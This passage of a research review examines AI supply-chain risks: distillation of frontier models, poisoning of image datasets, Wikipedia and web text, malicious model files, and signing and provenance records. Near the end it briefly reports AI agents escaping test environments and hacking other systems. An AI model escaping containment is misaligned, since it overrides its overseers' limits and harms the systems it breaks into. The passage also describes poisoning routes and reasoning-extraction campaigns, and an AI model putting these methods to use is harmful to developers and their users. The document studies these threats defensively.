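The individual scores suggest why it failed. The model most similar to the teacher, with 70.5 per cent agreement, was a control from the same developer and model family, which makes it a poor example of an unrelated model. Another control, the model from which the copies had started, agreed with the teacher on 27.8 per cent of questions. Two of the three copies agreed on only about 25 per cent, so copying had not made them more like the teacher on these questions.

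Researchers also use different definitions of descent between models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a test that compares two models' weights, so it needs both models' files. It can recognise fine-tuned or compressed models, but it treats distilled copies as unrelated. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect model, but assumes that nobody has altered the model to evade the test. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with 13 other models and couldn't clearly separate distilled students from other models by Chinese laboratories (p = 0.13). So far, it seems much easier to show that someone reused a model's weights than that someone trained on its answers.

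### Small students and frontier models

Small student models can learn from the answers of commercial models. *The Distillation Game* trained a 3-billion-parameter student on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The student's score on school maths rose from 0.8 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, depending on the teacher. On competition maths, it rose from 1.0 per cent to only 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent after training on questions and answers without reasoning.

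The student's size may have held it back. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distilled students came close to their teacher on an easy maths test when they had several attempts at each problem. But on a hard school competition, the smallest students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, succeeded at most a tenth as often as the teacher when they reasoned before answering. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which making the teacher stronger eventually made a student of fixed size worse.

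A small student model's failure is weak evidence that a frontier model is hard to copy, because a rival whose own model is only a few months behind could learn from answers that are useless to a student with 3 billion weights. A student's success on school maths doesn't show much about copying frontier abilities either, because many freely available models can already do school maths.

Tests with small student models give stronger evidence that a defence fails than that it works. If a small student learns something new from protected answers, they still contain useful information, and a larger student could probably learn from it too. But a larger student might learn from the answers even when a small one doesn't.

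The two benchmarks also used much less data, at most 10,000 queries, while a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes Chinese companies collecting billions of tokens from millions of exchanges. The amount of data also matters when judging companies' own figures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new methods cut the data collected by copiers by around 90 to 99 per cent. A campaign that lost 99 per cent of 16 million exchanges would still have 160,000, or 16 times as many as *DistillGuard* used. Nobody has published how much ability a near-frontier student model could gain from that many exchanges.

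To measure how much a closed model's answers add to a copy, a developer could use one of its own recent models as the student and a newer one as the teacher. It would need to test the student before copying, train a second student on a freely available model's answers to the same prompts, and compare the two students. Neither benchmark includes this comparison, although a rival would want it when deciding whether copying is worth the effort.

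## Measurements of the datasets, model files and software that developers reuse

Experiments show what an attacker could do under conditions that researchers set. Other researchers examine the public datasets, model files and software packages that developers reuse, without attacking them, to find out how exposed developers are in practice.

### Datasets that can change after release

Publishers release many image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, since storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy rules. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an outsider could take over by buying domain names that had expired. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022, then checked which of the missing ones a registrar was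 selling. These are their results for five of the datasets:

| Dataset (release year) | Images | Share on expired domains | Minimum share that $1,000 would buy | Minimum downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
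| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

For $60 a year, someone buying expired domains could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000, although not their captions. COYO-700M was exposed as soon as it was released, because it had taken nearly a year to compile and some of its domains had already expired.

An attacker can use expired domains to poison a dataset only if people still download images from them. To measure this, Carlini's team bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests those domains received. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on those domains, and they found more than 800. Their server answered every request with an error message, so they altered nobody's data.

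Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps it permanently. From the public edit history, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have put malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles in a snapshot. The estimate ignores bans and limits on editing, so they don't expect anyone to reach it in practice. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

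After the team warned the maintainers, six of the ten image datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. The check stops this attack completely, but it also rejects images that a website has only resized or compressed. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who turned on the check would have lost 62 per cent of the available images. That is a strong reason to leave it off. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

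For Wikipedia, the team suggested adding articles to each snapshot in random order, or delaying the snapshot's release so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits removed from about 50 to 90 per cent.

### Web text in 2026

Developers of language models take most of their text from web crawls. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern dataset. They instead asked how often text that a stranger adds to someone else's web page would end up in training data.

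They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Signs of a public comment section appeared on 3.4 per cent of them. The team then replaced real comments with test text in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through a published data-cleaning process. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters:

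0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

Graf's team calculate that getting 250 poisoned documents into a dataset would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automation. But their simulation started with the text already on the page, so it did not test whether moderators or spam filters would have removed it, and a page that shows comments may not accept them from strangers. The true success rate could therefore be well below 0.13 per cent. The team also ruled out online adverts as a route, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

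Some deliberate poison has already reached Common Crawl. Opponents of AI run "tarpits", which waste crawlers' time with endless generated pages, and at least one service that produces text and code containing intentional mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found eight web addresses where Reddit users said such tools were running, and downloaded every copy that Common Crawl had made of them between January and June 2026. Three of the addresses had yielded 564 different documents, 550 from tarpits and 14 from the poisoning service. Two other sites, run by a tarpit's developer, contributed another 4,353. One tarpit page from early 2025 was also in FineWeb, a cleaned dataset that developers use for pretraining.

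These numbers are tiny compared with an archive of billions of pages, and tarpit text is mostly nonsense meant to waste resources. The 14 documents also differ from the few hundred that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, all of which paired the same trigger with the same response. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples from the poisoning service by hand and found mistakes, such as invented facts or faulty logic, in 68 per cent of them, but the mistakes had no common target.

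The team also ran the service's code through the published filters of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The filters kept 93.6 per cent of it, almost as much as the 95.0 per cent they kept of ordinary code from GitHub, because they check the form of code and not whether it works.

### Model files that run code

A malicious model file can do harm as soon as someone opens it, whereas a poisoned dataset does harm only after it is used in training. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can import and run a function. This lets developers save unusual models, but it also lets a file's author run code on the computer of anyone who loads it. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a model doesn't run any code from the file.

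*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) and *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) show how common the risky formats are on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, and how often people abuse them.

| | Casey and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The 4,023 most downloaded repositories in March 2024 | 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with over 1,000 downloads a month |
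| Use of risky formats | 59% of 22,834 model files | 9.3% of repositories, with 9,544 Pickle files |
| Files checked for malicious code | 12,973, with the researchers' own tool | 8,859, with the website's scanner |
| Files flagged | 86 | 21 as "unsafe" and 2,998 as "caution" |
| False alarms | 72 | All 21 "unsafe" files |

In the second row, the 59 per cent figure counts files and the 9 per cent figure counts repositories, so the difference does not show that risky formats became less common. The 2024 study also used a broader definition of "unsafe", which included the ONNX format even though a victim would have to run the hidden code by hand.

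Casey's team loaded each file in an isolated environment and watched for suspicious actions, such as opening a network connection. Of the 14 files they judged malicious, nine let someone control the computer remotely. The other five did little more than open a browser window, list some files or print a message, and were probably tests. To check for missed cases, the team examined 383 random files by hand and found no malicious ones. The rate of missed files could still be as high as 0.8 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 100 files.

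Qin's team tested PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 files they considered harmless, and it flagged 177 (25 per cent). The rate for typical files is probably lower, because this sample combined the 21 false alarms with 685 files for which the website had no scan result. The "caution" label applied to a third of the files scanned, which is too many for it to be much use as a warning.

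DITTO, the team's own scanner, checks how a file uses each function it imports rather than only the function's name. It found all 92 malicious files in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on 9,544 clean files, which a few people could check by hand.

The spread of safetensors has reduced the danger less than adoption figures suggest. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7 per cent of adoptions came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, and that 98.7 per cent of repositories that used the tool kept the old file, which programs can still load.

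PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a mode that blocks any function not on an approved list. But *PickleBall* (2025) found that this mode rejected models in 219 of 1,426 repositories with Pickle files, about 15 per cent. Someone who needs one of those models has to turn off the protection or find another way to load it.

Safe weight files don't remove the problem either, because some models come with separate program files. A new design may need code that the standard library lacks, so the user switches on a setting that downloads the model author's code and runs it with the user's permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. The rates were higher on two other large model-sharing sites, OpenCSG (3.20 per cent) and ModelScope (4.65 per cent).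 Popular models can also include such code, and the study uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example.

One automatic checker flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. That figure is poor evidence of how many repositories are dangerous, because 78 per cent of the individual warnings concerned a single low-risk coding habit.

### The software behind an AI system

Loading and running a model requires a lot of other software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, estimated how much by assembling a reference system from open-source projects. They listed the tasks the system must perform, such as cleaning data, training, storing models and answering queries. They then used a language model to suggest projects for each task and kept the 48 with documented use in real products.

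The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Those packages depend on others, which brings the total to 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, so an operator who chooses these projects also takes on nearly four lines of package code for every line of project code. More than half of the code in the 48 projects belongs to shared infrastructure, such as the operating system and the tools that package and monitor programs. A fault in this infrastructure can affect data collection, training and use at the same time.

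These figures describe one plausible system, and many companies would use only part of it. In other ways the count is too low, because it leaves out packages that C and C++ projects need indirectly, along with graphics processor drivers. The number of packages also says little about how many are vulnerable. It does show how small risks add up. If each package independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would be is

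1 − 0.9999^11,508 = 68 per cent

The 1 in 10,000 is invented, but the risk is real, since attackers did compromise one widely used AI package, LiteLLM, in early 2026.

Reproducible builds protect ordinary software well against tampering. If two people compile the same source code in the same environment and get identical files, neither machine is likely to have added anything to them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this test does not work for trained models, because two training runs produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either.

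Rounding is one reason that retraining Wren on the same data can produce different weights. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the other 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits than this, but they do many additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. The tiny differences grow over millions of training steps, so getting different weights from the same data is not a sign of tampering.

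Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the steps of building a model separately. Steps such as cleaning data and converting file formats give the same result each time, so an outsider could repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training run would need another kind of check, such as special hardware that can prove which program it ran, or a statistical test of whether the weights look like they came from an honest run. The hardware check is not yet available for the largest training runs. The statistical test would probably miss a well-made backdoor, which affects very little of a model's behaviour. Even so, narrowing the problem to one step would be worthwhile, because an attacker could tamper with fewer steps undetected.

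### Signatures, component lists and provenance records

Without reproducible training, users have to rely on records that developers keep, starting with digital signatures. Sigstore, a free signing system, works for both models and datasets, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. A signed release goes through these steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of each file in the release.
2. The developer logs in through an existing account, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that links that identity to a signing key.
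3. The software signs the hashes with the key.
4. A public log records the signature and the identity, so that anyone can later see what was signed in the developer's name.
5. The user's software hashes the downloaded files again and checks the result against the signature, the certificate and the log.

The signing key is temporary, so developers don't have to guard one for years. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that whether developers adopt signing depends strongly on how well it fits into their usual tools.

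*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Those signatures apply to edits to a repository, an older practice than signing a whole model. A common format for signing models now exists, and the chip maker NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), users still have to arrange the signature check themselves when they download a model, and without that check the signature gives no protection.

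*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing some parts of a release, such as the weights, but not the templates and settings that also affect how the model behaves. Signing every part and checking the signatures at the time of use would close this gap. Even then, a valid signature shows only who released a file and that it is unchanged, not that the training data was clean.

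A *component list* names a model's version, licence, training datasets, parent model and related software, much like the bill of materials that Nichols and colleagues proposed for agents. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tests whether public information is good enough to compile useful lists. The researchers took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a 2026 snapshot of 2.9 million and used an automatic tool to build a list for each.

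The lists scored 54 out of 100 on average, and none scored above 69. The average is inflated because the tool awards 20 points for basic fields that it always fills in. Only 39 per cent of the lists named any training dataset, so searching them for a poisoned dataset would miss most of the affected models if those models were documented like the others. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22 per cent) were more than placeholder text.

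The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the nearly 98,000 models, which is hard to believe. Erfan and colleagues also generated the component lists themselves, so their study measures how well developers document models, not how many publish such lists.

In-toto and SLSA, two existing systems for *provenance records* in ordinary software, have each build step produce a signed statement of what ran, its settings, and the hashes of its inputs. For Wren, the data-cleaning step would record the hash of the cleaned dataset. The training step would list that hash among its inputs, along with the training program and settings, and record the hash of the finished weights. An auditor could then follow the hashes from the weights back to the data. If someone swapped the dataset between the two steps, the hash listed by the training step would not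 match the one recorded by the cleaning step.

Cesarano and Monperrus identify two limits of these systems. The first is the assumption that each product has a single line of descent and that repeating a step gives the same result. A model may come from several merged models, or from a teacher model and a dataset. The second, more serious limit is that an attacker who controls the training computers can poison a run and still produce a valid record of it, because those computers write the record.

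In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an enormous image dataset, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No system recorded which models had been trained on the dataset, so nobody could produce a full list of them. Companies have reasons to keep this information private, including trade secrets, licence terms and the fear of lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that disclosure will need legal or contractual pressure, and that records will have to prove particular facts without revealing everything else.

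### From exposure to attack

Most of these studies count opportunities for attack, but Carlini's team also looked for signs that someone had used the expired domains in an attack. They searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one match. It belonged to a domain speculator, whose server answered every image request with an advert.

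They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but they inspected only a few thousand of the about 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image, or roughly 0.1 per cent. An attack on a model trained on this dataset can need as few as 1,000 images, which might be on a handful of domains, so the search could easily have missed such an attack.

The $60 cost of poisoning a dataset is unlikely to deter attackers. The slow and uncertain reward is a better explanation, since the attacker has to wait for somebody to train a model on the data and may never learn whether the attack worked. Malicious code in a model file or software package can steal passwords the same day. This difference would explain why Casey's team found working attacks in model files while Carlini's team found none in datasets, though a program that opens a network connection is also much easier to recognise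 than a subtly altered picture.

The search methods are more likely to find attackers who don't hide. Zhang's team found the poisoned pages in Common Crawl because people had posted the URLs on Reddit, which a secretive attacker would not do. Scanners of model files check the instructions in a file but don't test the behaviour its weights produce, so they count a backdoored model in safetensors format as clean. The number of known attacks is therefore a minimum, and these scans provide no estimate of how common backdoors are in published weights.

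Dataset maintainers who kept the original images could reduce the uncertainty with fairly little effort by downloading the current images every few months, picking out those that changed after a domain changed hands, and having people look at a random sample. Carlini's team could only partly do this for LAION-400M because the original image files no longer existed.

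## Incident reports and government advisories

Researchers learn what attackers have done mostly from what victims and governments choose to publish. In 2026, much of this material concerned unauthorised distillation, and much of it came from companies accusing their competitors.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies), Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The campaigns concentrated on programming, using software tools and the reasoning that agents need.

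Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That fits a company that wants the best available answers to train on, although ordinary customers also switch to new models. Anthropic published none of the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check these claims.

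Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The last column shows each count divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
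| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

The Alibaba figures suggest that early counts can be much too low. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by a US think tank, cites Anthropic's June disclosure of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. Even if the September count includes all of those exchanges, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks from June 6 to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. Either daily traffic more than tripled or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.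 The same two explanations are possible for DeepSeek's rise from 150,000 exchanges in the February account to 12.1 million in two weeks of July.

It is also unclear how much of this traffic was copying. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research infrastructure, and Zhipu used it to grade and clean training data. The published counts don't separate these uses. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that how much ability a rival gains depends partly on how much computing power it has for training, so even a perfect count of copied answers would not measure that gain.

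The forwarding also harmed customers who had nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot sent it customers' passwords, internal company documents and police data, almost certainly without the customers' knowledge in at least one case. A component list or a signature on Kimi's weights would not have revealed that the data was going to another supplier, because the customers never received the model that answered them.

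### The American advisory and China's reply

In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic's September report lists all of the six except StepFun, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime.

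This overlap is only limited confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and some of the agencies' evidence may be Anthropic's own. The advisory also covers other developers' models, including GPT, Gemini and Grok, but its attribution section doesn't include the data behind its list of the models and skills that each company allegedly copied.

The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. It also includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, a month after R1. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, and the agencies may have meant those. If so, their list is not evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

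The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have trained on its answers without using false accounts or breaking terms of service. This suggests that the agencies recorded which models' answers Moonshot used, without always separating authorised from unauthorised use.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's researchers had written that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

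The agencies recommend, among other things, that American companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. This amounts to poisoning the copier's training data. A customer wrongly suspected of copying could also get bad answers and would find the subtle changes hard to notice. Published tests of altered answers, described earlier, give little reason to expect a large benefit.

China's government rejected the accusations within about a day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. Stan (2026) observed in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that this response addressed none of the claims about particular companies. As of September 10, no public rebuttal from the companies was known. Their silence is only weak evidence of guilt, since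 lawyers might advise a company to say nothing whether or not the accusation is true.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a more substantial argument from the commerce ministry. The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This argument is more about whether distillation is wrong than whether it happened. The comparison is fair if the Chinese models' licences allow distillation. It doesn't address the accusation about false accounts, because nobody needs a false account to download an open model and train on its answers.

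Both sides have something to gain, since Anthropic competes with the accused companies and uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, while China's government wants to prevent sanctions. Even so, large-scale unauthorised collection very probably took place, though the exact counts are less certain. Several American companies have reported it, the accusations are specific enough to be embarrassing if false, and officials haven't contested the details in their replies.

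The evidence is weakest on whether copying explains the quality of Chinese models. Gains from distillation are uneven, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations. On SCSP's index, which combines more than 50 tests, the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say distillation was under way while the lead grew. Copying may have kept the gap from growing further, or it may have mattered less than the agencies think. SCSP acknowledges that test scores can't be used to separate a company's own progress from what it gained by copying.

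### Anthropic's new defences

In October 2026, Anthropic said copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", a fall of 90 to 99 per cent, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). These tokens make up the text in which Claude works through a problem before answering. The figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers copiers collect or how good their models become.

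Anthropic concentrates on the reasoning because it is the most useful part for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese journalist 许, reports a test using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent.

How much protection this represents depends on the student's score before training, which the article does not give. If the student started at 60 per cent, summaries added 11.8 points, or 58 per cent of the 20.4 points that full reasoning would have added. If it started at 70 per cent, summaries added 1.8 of 10.4 points, or 17 per cent.

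许 describes three layers of defence:

- Anthropic restricts access to the reasoning. For example, API accounts created after August 31 can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation on some newer models.
- Classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning and block them.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

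Anthropic calls its evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it detects. The new defences might push copiers towards methods that Anthropic can't yet detect, which would make the measured fall too large. For example, suppose copiers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a day and Anthropic detected all of them. If they now take 10 million and Anthropic detects only 1 million, it would report a fall of 99 per cent when the true fall is 90 per cent.

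A fall in one company's figures may overstate the fall in copying as a whole, because copiers can also switch to other models or buy transcripts. In its September report, Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model. SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which doesn't require an account.

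The defences burden honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, but that could still mean up to 100,000 wrongly blocked requests for every 100 million honest ones, and customers would have to pay for the blocked requests. The restrictions on editing conversations are also spreading. According to Anthropic's support site, they apply to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and developers with legitimate reasons to edit conversations must use the alternatives Anthropic provides.

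Blocking copiers also lost Anthropic revenue, since copiers pay for what they use. The company has said publicly that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. This makes its claim to be blocking copiers more believable, though it has not published how much money it gave up. Other companies might prefer not to search thoroughly for copiers because they would lose revenue too.

OpenAI reported a similar problem on September 30, when it disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning that had begun by early July. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary interactions and did not break into a database or reach stored user conversations. In November the company published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, with results from an internal test. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) gives the success rate for extracting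 protected reasoning from earlier prompts as 54.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If the rate is per attempt and real copiers make the same kinds of attempts as OpenAI's testers, a copier would now need about 270 times as many attempts for each success. But an adaptive attacker would look for a method that still works and repeat it, so a low average rate in an internal test doesn't guarantee a low rate in practice.

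O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for it and it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Hiding it may let a harmful process run longer before anyone notices. This is a serious objection for companies that let agents work unsupervised. A developer could limit the damage by monitoring the full reasoning, but its customers would then have to trust the developer to notice and report problems.

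### Compromised packages

Notices about malicious software packages are usually more useful than reports of distillation, because maintainers can name the affected versions and others can examine them. PyTorch's maintainers published a good example at the end of 2022. Someone had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, under the same name as a package that PyTorch's experimental "nightly" versions needed. The standard installer preferred the copy on PyPI.

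The malicious copy collected information from the user's computer, including files that could contain login keys, and sent it to an outside server. It affected people who installed the nightly version of PyTorch on Linux between December 25 and 30. After learning of it on December 30, the maintainers removed the dependency, renamed their own package and reserved the new name on the public index. The ordinary releases, which far more people use, were not affected.

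In December 2024 attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. According to an analysis later published by PyPI's staff, the attackers first tampered with the project's automatic build system, which then published two malicious versions. A few days later they used a stolen access token to publish two more.

In the first attack, the malicious code entered while the system was building the package, so the project's source code looked clean. The provenance records for the two versions from that attack correctly showed that they came from the project's own build system, so a user who checked the records would have found nothing wrong. The two versions from the second attack had no such records, which helped investigators work out that the attackers had changed their method.

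Attackers compromised LiteLLM and, in April 2026, PyTorch Lightning. In the PyTorch and Ultralytics cases, the attackers wanted passwords or free computing power, and there is no sign that they tried to change anyone's model. But login keys stolen from a machine learning engineer's computer could give attackers access to training data or model weights.

Criminals also use stolen keys to AI services. Anthropic describes an extortion group that stole one company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One of the group's affiliates broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A developer can lose data through a supplier in this way even after following every sensible rule about packages.

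### Poisoning as a public hobby

Some data poisoners work openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post false stories written to look like the personal accounts that AI developers value. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, based partly on a post that also gave the vice president's age as 205.

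This is good evidence that a group of pranksters can affect live search answers, but not that they poisoned a model. An AI search tool usually finds web pages when someone asks a question and gives them to a language model to summarise. False pages can make the summary wrong without changing the model's weights. The error disappears when the tool stops retrieving those pages, whereas a falsehood in the weights can remain until somebody retrains the model.

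AdNews says DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the story, which could mean either that the model was trained on it or that it retrieved it through search. The timing suggests retrieval, because the story was about an event in June and the false answer had appeared, and apparently been corrected, by mid-August. An investigator could have tested this by asking the same model the same question with search switched off. If the model still reported the death, the story was probably in its weights. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

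Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that these attacks are fairly effective and don't require much published material. That is plausible for search, especially on subjects few other pages cover. Ford also pointed out that companies do much the same when they write web pages to influence what AI systems recommend. A count of poisoning attempts would therefore depend on whether it included marketing.

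Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire. The company says its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Those figures don't measure how well it would catch a secret campaign.

The study of anti-AI tools in Common Crawl found that some deliberately false text reaches the archives that developers train on. No public report shows that text from such a group changed a trained model. Developers can also easily exclude a group that is openly labelled, although copies of its stories elsewhere would remain. AdNews, for instance, reprinted part of the rabies story but explained that it was false, and a model trained on that copy might learn this too.

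### Stolen weights and escaped agents

No leading AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that someone stole the weights of its best model. The distillation reports describe people querying models rather than taking files.

The weights of some less valuable models have leaked. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, confirmed that intruders had breached its code repositories, and its image models then circulated online. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies appeared on public file-sharing networks about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

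In two of these three cases, the weights seem to have come from somebody who had permission to use them, which supports the emphasis on insiders in threat models. But three cases are too few to show what share of thefts involve insiders. They are also a skewed sample, because the public learned of all three when the files appeared online, and a government or rival company that stole weights would have good reason to keep them private.

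Possible intruders now include AI agents. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An August post listed on OpenAI's *Security* page concerns an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. These disclosures are not evidence that an agent stole weights or altered a published model, but they mean that a developer can't assume every intruder is a person with a motive. An agent under test may already have computing power and access inside the company, and an investigator reading the logs may at first blame the employee who started it for its actions.

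### Estimating what nobody reported

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many cases two separate lists have both missed. Anthropic's September report names seven companies and the American advisory names six, with five in common. If the lists were independent, the estimated total would be

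7 × 6 ÷ 5 = 8.4

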